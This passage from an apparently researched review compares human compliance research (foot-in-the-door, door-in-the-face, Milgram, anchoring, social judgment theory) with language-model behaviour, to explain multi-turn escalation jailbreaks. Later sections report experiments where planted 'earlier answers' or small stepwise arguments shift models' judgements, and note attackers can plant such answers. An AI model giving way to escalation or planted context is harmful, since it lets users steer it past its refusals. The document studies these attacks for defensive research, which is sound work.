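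The two accounts are hard to separate, because both predict that people who have said yes once will say yes again. Dolinski (2009) reported foot-in-the-door results that he considered a serious challenge to self-perception theory. Gamian-Wilk defended the theory in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, arguing that a changed self-image can raise compliance. The paper also argued that there may be two separate foot-in-the-door strategies that work by different mechanisms. If so, the effect has no single cause, and a language model could respond as people do to one strategy but not the other.

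Cognitive dissonance is the third possible explanation. According to this theory, people who act against their own attitudes feel an unpleasant tension, which they usually relieve by changing the attitude to match the act. The theory works better when the first step is already slightly wrong. Someone who has told a small lie or given a stranger a mild electric shock can feel better by deciding that it was acceptable, and the next step then seems less bad. The theory explains the soap experiment poorly, because answering questions about soap doesn't conflict with anything most people believe.

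The standard laboratory test of dissonance, called induced compliance, has people write an essay against their own opinion. Some seem free to decline, while others have no choice. Dissonance should be stronger in the first group, because people who had no choice can blame the experimenter. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, ran this test in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants and added a third group that freely wrote an essay on a neutral subject.

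Choice made no difference, but both groups that argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than the group that wrote about a neutral subject. The results held across laboratories and when Vaidis and colleagues changed which participants they excluded and how they measured attitudes.

So the act did change attitudes, but apparently not for the reason that dissonance theory gives. Self-perception theory doesn't easily explain the result either. If people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, they should learn little from something they had to do. A simpler possibility is that people who spend several minutes thinking up arguments for a position find some of them convincing, whether or not they chose to do it.

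One failed replication does not refute dissonance theory, since participants may not have felt free enough, or guilty enough, to experience much tension. But *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) found that many of the older studies had too few participants. Dissonance may still explain why some people go on from one bad act to the next, but it is too uncertain a basis for a theory of escalation attacks.

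### One switch at a time

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s resemble an escalation attack much more than a survey about soap does. One person makes all the requests, without pause, and they lead to an act that almost everyone would call wrong. Uzelac and Yang explain in *Obedience to Authority* that the participant played a teacher and had to punish a learner's mistakes with electric shocks, using a row of 30 switches that rose from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four increasingly insistent set phrases. In the baseline condition, 65% of participants went all the way to 450 volts.

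Stephen Gilbert argued in 1981 that the small increments were responsible. Each switch was only 15 volts stronger than the last, so a participant who had just given 150 volts had no obvious reason to refuse 165. Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb call this a multiple foot-in-the-door. They think it helps explain how ordinary Germans came to take part in Nazi crimes, beginning with painting a Star of David on a shop window. This example can't show that the explanation is right, however natural it seems, because most of what happened in Germany in those years, including the growing danger of refusing, also happened gradually.

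A proper test has to compare a graded series of shocks with an immediate demand for a severe one. Dolinski and Grzyb ran such a test in 2016, but Grzyb and Doliński (2017) still wrote in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* that nobody had demonstrated Gilbert's interpretation empirically. Grzyb and Dolinski (2020) tested it in two more studies in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*, and neither appears to have supported it.

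These tests are limited because researchers now usually stop at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts, to spare participants distress. Going straight to 150 volts is a much smaller leap than going straight to 450. Gradual increases may matter more at higher voltages, where few people would press the switch if it were the first one they had seen, but ethics committees are unlikely to approve a study that tests this.

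Milgram's own results give more reasons for doubt. According to Uzelac and Yang, full obedience ranged from 0% to 92.5% across his variations of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 conditions in which full obedience meant continuing to the maximum voltage, and found an overall rate of 43.6% among 740 participants. Full obedience depended on, among other things, how directive and legitimate the experimenter was, how far away he was, how close the participant was to the learner, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. Participants in all of these conditions faced a rising series of shocks, so the series cannot explain why obedience varied so much between them.

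In another of Milgram's conditions, participants could choose how strong a shock to give the learner. Only 2.5% went up to the strongest one. A series of small steps evidently does not lead most people to escalate that far unless someone is pressing them to.

What happens at each step also matters, because the moral meaning of a shock can change suddenly even when the voltage rises gradually. In the baseline procedure, the learner first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. In Milgram's comparable condition, 82.5% of participants continued past this point, and most of them went on to the end. About half of those who refused at any stage had done so by the learner's first demand, although the step from 135 to 150 volts was no larger than any other. If people judged each shock only by its distance from the last, so many of them would have had no reason to stop there.

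Another explanation is that people find it unpleasant to defy someone face to face. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites a comparison of Milgram's conditions in which an average of 54.61% of participants continued to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11.25% when they could stop without one. The conditions also differed in other ways, but the gap is far larger than the usual effect of a small first request.

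Milgram's finding of high obedience has been replicated, at least up to 150 volts. In Burger's 2009 partial replication, 70% of participants were prepared to continue past that point, not significantly fewer than Milgram's 82.5%. In their 2017 experiment, Grzyb and Doliński warned half of the participants that they would later swap places with the learner. The warning made no detectable difference, and 35 of the 40 participants pressed all ten switches. In the standard version of the 2025 experiment, 36 of 40 did. These results are solid evidence that people obey in this setting, but they only weakly support the idea that people obey because the shocks increase by small amounts.

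### Sliding or jumping into dishonesty

Experiments on cheating usually have nobody giving orders, so it is easier to see whether a person's own earlier acts lead to worse ones. David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues ran four such experiments for *The Slippery Slope* (2015). Participants could cheat for money over several rounds. For some, the reward for cheating grew from round to round, while others were suddenly offered the large reward. People were more likely to cheat for the large reward if it had grown gradually.

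Welsh and colleagues attributed this to moral disengagement, psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse their own bad conduct. A small offence is easy to excuse, and people can then reuse the excuse for a larger one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the researchers prevented cheating in one experiment by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the opportunity to cheat.

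Two years later, Köbis and colleagues found the opposite for bribery. Players competing for a contract could gain an unfair advantage by bribing an official. Some could offer a severe bribe straight away, while others could do so only after a milder form of corruption. Four experiments showed that severe bribery was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly. Jacobs reported in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* that this went against the popular idea that breaking a small rule gives people licence to break a larger one.

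The two sets of results may not contradict each other. In the cheating experiments the act stayed much the same while the reward grew, whereas in the bribery experiments Köbis and colleagues kept the payoff constant while the act became worse. Perhaps people get used to an offence they keep repeating, but find it easier to override their conscience once for a serious offence than several times while working up to it. Nobody has established this, and it is just as reasonable to conclude that the effect of gradual temptation depends on details psychologists don't yet understand.

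Data from research on dishonesty also call for extra caution, because journals have retracted several well-known papers in the field. One of them, published in 2012 and retracted in 2021, claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of at the bottom. Neither the cheating study nor the bribery study appears to be among the retracted papers, but each depends on a single team's experiments. Independent replications would be stronger evidence for their findings than the lack of a retraction.

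### Starting with a refusal

Persuaders can also use the opposite technique, called door-in-the-face, in which they ask for far too much, wait for the refusal and then ask for what they wanted all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced it in 1975. They asked students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 16.7% of students who were asked only about the zoo trip.

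Cialdini and colleagues thought that people were returning a concession: the requester had given something up, so they felt they should too. A competing explanation is perceptual contrast, in which two hours at the zoo sound like little compared with two years of counselling. This resembles contrast in social judgment theory, with the refused request as the reference point, and the finding by Fink and colleagues that a moderate message had more effect after an extreme one.

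The original experiments suggest that contrast does not fully explain the effect. Some students heard about the counselling but did not have to refuse it before the researcher asked about the zoo, and 25% of them agreed to the zoo trip. In another experiment, a different person made each request, and only 10.5% agreed to the smaller one. Two years of counselling should make an afternoon at the zoo look small no matter who mentions it. The effect seems to require that the student refuse the large request and that the same person then make the smaller one.

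Half a century later, researchers still disagree about the causes. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) reviews the human evidence and finds partial support for four explanations: returned concessions, contrast between the requests, guilt about refusing, and social responsibility.

The effect has held up better than its explanations. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues reported a preregistered replication of the original 1975 study, for which they approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. Their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, described the results as almost exactly the same pattern as in 1975. This is only one replication, however, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists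 no others in its entry *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*.

The effect is much smaller across the whole literature than in the original experiment. The meta-analyses that Jordan cites give correlations of about 0.07 to 0.15, compared with 0.35 in that experiment. One meta-analysis gives an odds ratio of 1.46, so the odds that someone says yes are 1.46 times as high after they refuse a large request. In the original experiment, they were five times as high. If 16.7% of people would normally grant a request, an odds ratio of 1.46 raises the share to about 23%, while a ratio of five raises it to 50%.

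According to Jordan's review, door-in-the-face works only if both requests are part of one continuing interaction, with no delay between them. Changing the requester reverses the effect unless the first requester stays in the room. The technique works best for good causes, and an outrageous first request can make people less willing to agree to the second than if they had been asked for it directly. Door-in-the-face suits a single conversation, whereas foot-in-the-door does better with a delay or a different requester.

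On average, both techniques work slightly better than a direct request, which is hard for any theory based only on distance to explain. If a request looks small after a larger one, it should look large after a smaller one, and foot-in-the-door should fail. If people instead accept whatever is close to the last thing they considered, asking first for two years of counselling should make no difference or make them less likely to agree. The first request's effect on the relationship between the two people, or on how the person being asked sees herself, must sometimes outweigh its effect on how the second request looks.

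### Which findings can bear a comparison

Door-in-the-face is the best supported of these effects, though it is small. It has a successful preregistered replication, and researchers can test its conditions in a model, most importantly that the effect should vanish when a different person makes the second request. The evidence for foot-in-the-door is strong enough to compare the direction of the effect in humans and models, but not its size, because the best-known percentages come from the first study and the direct replication mostly failed. A fair comparison should also use the human results for cases where the same person makes both requests with no delay, which are the least favourable to the effect.

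Milgram's experiments are good evidence about pressure from an authority, but not about the effect of small steps. They might be a useful comparison for a model that gave way to an insistent user. The studies of cheating and bribery point in opposite directions, so a model could match one of them no matter how it behaved.

Most of the experiments on favours also used requests that were inconvenient but harmless, and many people who refused to put the sign on their lawn would have seen nothing wrong in agreeing. A model's refusal of a forbidden request is closer to a refusal on principle, and there is much less evidence on how small first requests affect refusals of that kind. With ordinary favours, a small first request typically raises compliance by ten or fifteen percentage points. If small steps turn a model's near-certain refusal into near-certain compliance, their effect is far larger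 than the one shown in people, which is a reason to look for a different cause.

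## Is numerical anchoring the same effect, and do people and models both show it?

The word "anchor" has several meanings, and descriptions of escalation attacks often use it to suggest that the early turns can cause a model to go from refusing to complying. In social judgment theory, an anchor is a person's own position. In numerical anchoring, it is a number the person has already considered. In discussions of attacks, it usually means the harmless opening of a conversation or the model's own earlier replies, which supposedly set the standard for later ones. Numerical anchoring is one of the best-established effects in psychology, and language models show something like it, so it is easy to mistake evidence of it for evidence of the other two.

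### A wheel of fortune and a long multiplication

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described the standard anchoring experiment. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among people who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

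Researchers often express the strength of the effect as an anchoring index:

(estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no influence, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Here the index is 20/55, or about 0.36.

The anchor can also be a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but 512 for those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't adjust the result upward enough. This version is closer to a conversation with a language model, whose input includes its own earlier replies, but the students were only estimating a quantity.

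### Why does the number matter?

Suppose someone has to say whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than 800 metres and then estimate its height. The oldest explanation of anchoring, insufficient adjustment, is that she starts at 800 and moves down until she reaches a number that seems plausible. If she considers anything from 200 to 400 metres plausible, she stops at 400. If she had started at 100, she would have moved up and stopped at 200.

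Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this into a formula. After time t, she has moved

⌊t / p⌋ · s, up to a maximum of n · s

where p is the length of each pause, s is the size of each step, n is the largest number of steps she will take, and the brackets mean rounding down. With steps of 100 metres, one per second, she is at 600 after two seconds and at 400 after four. People in a hurry should therefore stay closer to the anchor.

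Four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total found no sign of a link between time pressure and the strength of anchoring. The correlation was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). In the last study, hurried participants took about 4 seconds per question and the others about 10, and the anchors influenced both groups strongly. Röseler and colleagues concluded that researchers should abandon the current version of the model, though they still think people adjust in some way, perhaps by moving back and forth.

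The second explanation is selective accessibility. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) describes how the comparison brings to mind information that fits the anchor. Someone who has just considered an 800-metre tower thinks of facts about very tall structures and uses them in her estimate. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the theory's main findings.

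The third explanation, scale distortion, is that the anchor changes how large other numbers seem. After 800 metres, 300 sounds small, so a person with a fairly tall tower in mind chooses a higher number. Sherif's experiment with lifted weights found a similar contrast, in which a heavy reference weight lowered the students' ratings of the other weights. With numerical anchors, though, the contrast moves the estimate closer to the anchor.

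Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested the scale distortion explanation on 512 people in Prague. A simulated slot machine generated a random number from 1 to 1,000 for each of 13 objects, and participants said whether the object was larger or smaller than that many metres. They then estimated all 13 sizes. Twelve other questions separated each anchor from its estimate, which should have undone any distortion. Even so, estimates were about 234 metres higher at the top of the anchor range than at the bottom, an index of roughly 0.23. The anchor for the previous object had no clear effect. The result does not rule out scale distortion entirely, because participants may have recalled each anchor when they made the estimate.

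*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a more recent preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, varied many of the conditions that these theories disagree about. Its results fitted adjustment and explanations based on noise in people's estimates best, and selective accessibility less well. But adjustment has failed a direct test of its prediction about time, so there is no agreed human mechanism to compare with when claiming that anchoring works the same way in models as in people.

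### Strong when people consider the number, absent when they don't

The anchoring effect is much better established than its explanations. In the Many Labs project (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions in 36 samples from several countries and found significant effects for all four in every sample. The table gives the results as d, the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups in standard deviations. It also includes a replication of incidental anchoring, in which a number is present but people aren't asked to consider it.

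| Question | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the United States | 0.93 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest | 0.93 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 0.93 | 1.79 |
| Distance from San Francisco to New York | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| Sales estimate with a number merely present | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The 0.93 figure is an average over 15 questions from an experiment with a different design, so the effect did not necessarily grow. Klein and colleagues also gave people the anchoring information directly instead of asking for a comparison first. Some participants may have taken the number as a hint.

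The last row comes from *Many Labs 2* (2018), as recorded in FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*. The original claim was that, for example, people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and colleagues (2020) ran three further studies in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?* and found no such effect, although standard anchoring worked well in the same research. They suggest that people have to think about a number explicitly for it to act as an anchor.

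*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after corrections for publication bias. Effects vary enormously between studies, and they are smaller, and sometimes absent, when the number is incidental, measures something else or is openly random. The most famous demonstration, which used a wheel of fortune, is therefore a case where anchoring tends to be weaker. People probably anchor partly because they treat the number as information. For prices, *Anchoring in economics* pooled 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than early reports suggested.

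Paying people for good answers does little to reduce anchoring. *Cognitive Biases*, by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on anchoring and other problems, and offered some of them very high rewards for good answers. Those students took 40% longer but did only slightly better, if at all. The meta-analysis did find weaker anchoring in studies with incentives, but those studies may have differed in other ways. The metastudy varied incentives directly and found little or no effect.

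Debiasing instructions did reduce anchoring in the metastudy. The best-known technique is to consider the opposite, which means thinking of reasons the anchor might be wrong. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) presented it as a remedy for selective accessibility. The technique could help even if that theory is mistaken, because looking for contrary evidence is useful whatever caused the error.

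### Anchoring in language models

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3, on 30 short management decisions covering six human biases. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in the feature meant to cause the bias, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered each version ten times on a 7-point or 11-point scale.

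Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that clearly went in the same direction in models as in people. An anchor moved the average answer by 16% of the scale's length, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale, and every model showed the effect. The models reliably showed the reverse of the human framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether a problem mentions gains or losses, so a general tendency to copy human errors can't explain the anchoring.

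Kraishan's standardised effect of 1.89 is not directly comparable with the values from Many Labs, because Kraishan averaged ten answers before calculating each score, which removes much of the variation that makes human effects look smaller. The raw shift is not directly comparable either, because Kraishan divided it by the length of the answer scale instead of the distance between two anchors. The experiment shows that models and people move in the same direction, but it does not show which move further.

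Kraishan found no reliable decline in anchoring bias as models reasoned more. Some models were allowed to write out their thinking before they answered, with limits of up to 8,192 tokens (the fragments in which models process text). Kraishan analysed the number of tokens each model used rather than the limits, because GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit and DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest one. An instruction to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, by about a tenth on average (p = .057). This result is promising but comes from very few problems.

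Other experiments have reached different conclusions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites two 2025 studies, one of them on price negotiations, in which reasoning models were less susceptible to anchors. Jhang also cites a study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained susceptible. Warnings have also had mixed results. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a paper on models that see a previous score before grading an answer, cites research by Sumita and colleagues in which prompts that made models aware of their biases worked well. In Lou and Sun's experiments, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor fully removed the effect.

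Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers set up their tests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses 2,430 versions of one experiment to show that reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about whether models anchor at all. The versions differ in which of nine models they test, and in the system prompt, anchor distance, question, presentation of the anchor and rule for outliers. Famous questions are another problem, because a model may have read about them in training. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated the question about African countries but left it out of the overall results for this reason.

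Following a number can also be sensible if it comes from a reliable source. Jhang's experiment sets anchors at one and a half times the true answer or two thirds of it, and attributes the same number to either an unrelated random generator or a reliable reference source. A model has a bias if its estimates move toward the number whichever source is given. Jhang also tested a possible remedy, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. Of 45 preregistered tests covering anchoring and other biases, 11 came out in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance, and it was an increase in error.

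Confidence seems to reduce anchoring in both people and models. In the metastudy, people who thought they knew more about a subject showed less anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar finding by Owusu and Feldman. Models could resist an anchor when they were confident, even if they were wrong, while models with low confidence shifted toward the anchor even when their original answers were accurate. If this extends to refusals, anchoring should be weakest for requests that a model refuses almost every time.

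### From a shifted number to a granted request

An anchoring result shows that earlier text shifted a later estimate. This is a modest finding for a language model, because every reply depends on the whole context. Numerical anchoring also fits escalation attacks badly, partly because it works in the wrong direction. An anchor pulls later answers towards itself, so a harmless opening should keep the model's later replies harmless, and an attacker who relied on anchoring would open with something extreme. If each reply becomes a new anchor for the next, anchoring might explain why the sixth reply resembles the fifth. Something else would have to explain why the sixth goes further, because the anchor would pull it back towards the fifth.

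Anchoring isn't evidence for a latitude of acceptance either. The case for small steps depends on distant messages losing their effect, but in the metastudy more extreme anchors had larger effects.

A shifted estimate also doesn't show commitment, since nobody in the wheel experiment had agreed to anything or had a past choice to defend. Kraishan's problems tested models for both anchoring and escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing plan because one has already invested in it. All seven models leaned slightly against escalation on average, though with only five problems this was not statistically reliable. Models can evidently be susceptible to anchors without showing the human tendency to stand by an earlier decision.

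A refusal also differs from an estimate because an estimate can move a little, while a model that refuses outright has to switch to another kind of answer. In experiments by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, anchoring was inconsistent when people answered on a visual scale and absent when they chose between two options. The two-option study had only 60 participants, so it is at most weak evidence that outright refusals would resist anchoring. It is less relevant to models that can partly comply, since an anchor might shift how much detail they give.

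Researchers could first test for a link between anchoring and escalation by checking whether the models that anchor most are also the most susceptible to escalation, controlling for general ability. This would be difficult with people, because Röseler, Weber and colleagues found that existing methods do not reliably measure an individual's susceptibility to anchoring, based on more than 50,000 estimates (*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*). A model can answer thousands of questions in fresh conversations, though its score would need to be consistent across different ways of asking.

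A second test would have a model consider either a trivial request or a grave one, then rate how serious a borderline request is, and then decide whether to grant the borderline request. If the first request changes the rating but not the decision, anchoring affects the model's judgement without weakening its refusal.

The most direct test would suppress anchoring in a model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways* ranks a model's internal components by how much they contribute to the effect. Researchers could suppress the highest-ranked components, confirm that irrelevant numbers no longer shift the model's estimates, and repeat an escalation attack with the same final request. If the attack succeeds as often as before, anchoring does not explain its success.

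## Do language models have a latitude of acceptance?

Anchoring experiments can't show whether a model has a latitude of acceptance, because the anchor is not a view at a known distance from the model's own. Wang and Koch's experiment on moral dilemmas measures that distance. In most of the models they tested, an argument for a nearby answer moved the model a much larger share of the way to that answer than an argument for a distant one did. This is good evidence for something like a latitude of acceptance in moral opinions, although the details fit the human theory less well.

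### Moral dilemmas at measured distances

Wang and Koch gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as how to share scarce resources and how severely to punish someone. Each dilemma offered two options, and the model answered with a digit from 1 (strongly prefers the first) to 7 (strongly prefers the second). The dilemmas have no correct answer, so a model that changes its answer isn't just correcting a mistake.

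A single digit would hide small changes. A model might answer 3 both before and after an argument, even though the probability of a 3 had dropped from 90% to 60%. For seven of the models, the researchers therefore read the probabilities directly. If ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to digit i as its answer, then

P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

where the sum runs over the seven digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't reveal these probabilities, so they asked it each question 20 times and counted the answers.

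Wang and Koch took the most probable digit as the model's own position. They then showed the model the dilemma again, with a reminder of its answer and a one- or two-sentence argument for a digit on the other side of the scale, between one and six points away. GPT-4o had written the arguments in advance. They measured how far the model's average answer moved towards the digit argued for and divided this by the distance, so 100% would mean that the average had reached that digit.

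| Model | Share of the gap closed at a distance of 2 or less | At a distance of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% |

Six models closed 31% to 50% of a short gap and 7% to 24% of a long one. The drop was statistically reliable in all of them except Qwen-3.7-Max. Qwen-2.5 closed about the same share at any distance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did the opposite of what the theory predicts.

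Social judgment theory makes its prediction about the amount of change, which can be larger for a more distant argument even when the model closes a smaller share of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would move about 0.9 points for an argument two points away and 0.6 points for one five points away, which fits the theory. GPT-5.4-mini would move about 0.9 and 1.2 points at the same distances. On this rough calculation, the amount of change clearly falls with distance only in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o.

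Wang and Koch also measured how much the whole set of probabilities shifted, regardless of direction. In Phi-4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the fitted curve rises with distance and turns down a little beyond four points, much like the curve Nash drew for people. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 showed no reliable relationship on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore the only model that fits the theory in every respect.

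Distant arguments might also fail because they are worse arguments. To check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit to the intended answer, without telling it the distances. Controlling for these ratings, and for each argument's length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%.

An effect of extremity is harder to rule out. An argument can be six points away only if the model started at 1 or 7, while a short step to the other side of the scale has to start near the middle. Wang and Koch controlled for extremity and confidence in a regression, and greater distance still went with less acceptance in seven of the eight models, significantly so in five. But a regression can't fully separate distance from extremity when long steps hardly ever start from moderate answers or short ones from extreme answers, a problem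 the early studies of ego-involvement also had.

The model's own position is also less stable than the method suggests. GPT-4o reworded 16 of the dilemmas in two ways, and the most probable answer was the same for the original and both rewordings in only 50% to 75% of those dilemmas, depending on the model. Most of the changes were small, but even small changes matter when the distance in question is only two points.

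### Where does the latitude end?

To find the edge of the latitude, Wang and Koch looked at the probability of the exact answer the argument supported. They fitted two straight lines to this probability, joined at a breakpoint where the effect of distance changes. They estimated the breakpoint at 2.3 to 3.6 points for older models and 4.0 to 4.6 for newer ones, and concluded that newer models accept a wider range of views.

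This conclusion is less certain than the distance effect. Only five of the eight breakpoints are well determined, and only two of those are for newer models (4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.5 for GPT-5.4). The 4.6 figure is for Qwen-3.7-Max, for which the fit to the full data failed. Among the older models, Phi-4 has a breakpoint of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 4.7 that includes both of the newer models' estimates. The breakpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2 is the distance at which acceptance stopped rising, so it isn't the edge of a latitude in the same sense.

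Beyond the breakpoint, the exact answer argued for almost never became more likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it practically no probability in 157 trials at distances of four to six points, but the model's average answer still moved 12% of the way toward it. The low probability therefore doesn't establish complete rejection, since a listener who compromises might move from 2 to 3 after an argument for 7 and never answer 7.

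Wang and Koch repeated the test on four models with 17 factual questions that all four had answered correctly beforehand. Three models showed no significant effect of distance, and the fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, showed a weak and irregular one. Wang and Koch think this suggests that the latitude is specific to moral judgement, although they note that 17 questions is a small sample. A simpler explanation is that the models were sure of the facts and barely moved at any distance, so distance could make little difference. If a firm refusal is more like a known fact than an opinion on a dilemma, a single argument may not shift it at any distance.

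### Whose answer was it?

Reminding the model of its earlier answer could itself have affected these results. In their second study, Wang and Koch left out the arguments and planted a false earlier answer, a digit to which the model had given some probability, but not the highest. They attributed this digit to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. The table shows how often the planted digit then became more probable than the model's real first choice.

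| Model | Attributed to the model itself | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

No model reliably gave more weight to the user's answer than to its own. This is some evidence against the idea that models yield mainly to please the user. In further tests on four models, the effect of self-attribution depended mostly on a single possessive word marking the answer as the model's. GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max accounted for nearly all of the effect.

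The effect is much weaker in the newer models, but a planted digit can still sway them. GPT-5.4 adopted the digit 12% of the time when it appeared as the model's own earlier answer, but 85% of the time when the researchers phrased it as an instruction to consider that position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 19% and 54%. Perhaps these models took the instruction as a hint about which answer the user wanted.

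Here too, planted digits further from the model's real answer gained significantly less probability in seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the seven, so its odd result with arguments may not mean that it lacks a latitude altogether. These results support the first study with many more trials and with digits on both sides of the scale.

Wang and Koch then gave the models a short argument for their real first choice. Seven of the eight models still favoured the planted digit in 26% to 47% of the trials in which they had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. The researchers call these commitments remarkably durable, but that one argument reversed most of them in every model except Qwen-2.5. How the researchers had planted the digit made little difference to whether a model kept it.

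When an attacker plants an answer in a model's context, the model has no other memory to check it against, so the planted answer can work as well as one the model actually gave. The effect resembles commitment in people, but it can occur without the model having committed to anything.

### Do models ever move away?

The first study found no boomerang effect. Even at distances of four points or more, all eight models moved towards the argument on average. The averages could hide some cases of movement away, but the pattern fits the version of the theory in which distant messages are much less persuasive but don't backfire.

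One result in their third study looks more like a boomerang effect. A model answered a dilemma and gave its reasons, read arguments from three other copies of itself with assigned positions, and answered again. When all three disagreed, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini became more confident in their original answers, by 22 and 25 percentage points.

The opposition may not have caused the rise in confidence. Before giving its second answer, the model also read its first answer and the reasons for it, which could have raised its confidence even if nobody had disagreed. Confidence also tended to rise most where the model had been least sure at first. To show a boomerang effect, a researcher would need to repeat the discussion without the opposing messages and find a smaller rise.

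Most models in this study gave way to some extent. When all three copies disagreed with a model, the probability of its original answer fell below one half in 41.5% of trials with the five more capable models and in 91.5% with Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. The more capable models mostly kept their original answers if even one copy agreed with them, much like people in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Copies with more distant positions had less influence, but a judge model also rated their arguments as less persuasive, so this is weaker evidence about distance than the first study provides.

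Research on groups of models hasn't always found a limit based on distance. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) explains "bounded confidence", a rule from opinion simulations in which agents ignore opinions too far from their own, which is roughly a latitude of acceptance without the boomerang effect. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) studied discussions between language models and found that models were more likely to accept opinions that agreed with the way the discussion had been framed. They found neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement. Whether a model changes its opinion may therefore depend on the direction of the change as well as the distance.

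Some simulations can't show whether language models have a latitude of acceptance, because their designers build one in. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) updates each agent's opinion using a formula based on social judgment theory that includes a latitude of acceptance. Its agents would show one even if the underlying language model had none.

### Fifty verdicts in a row

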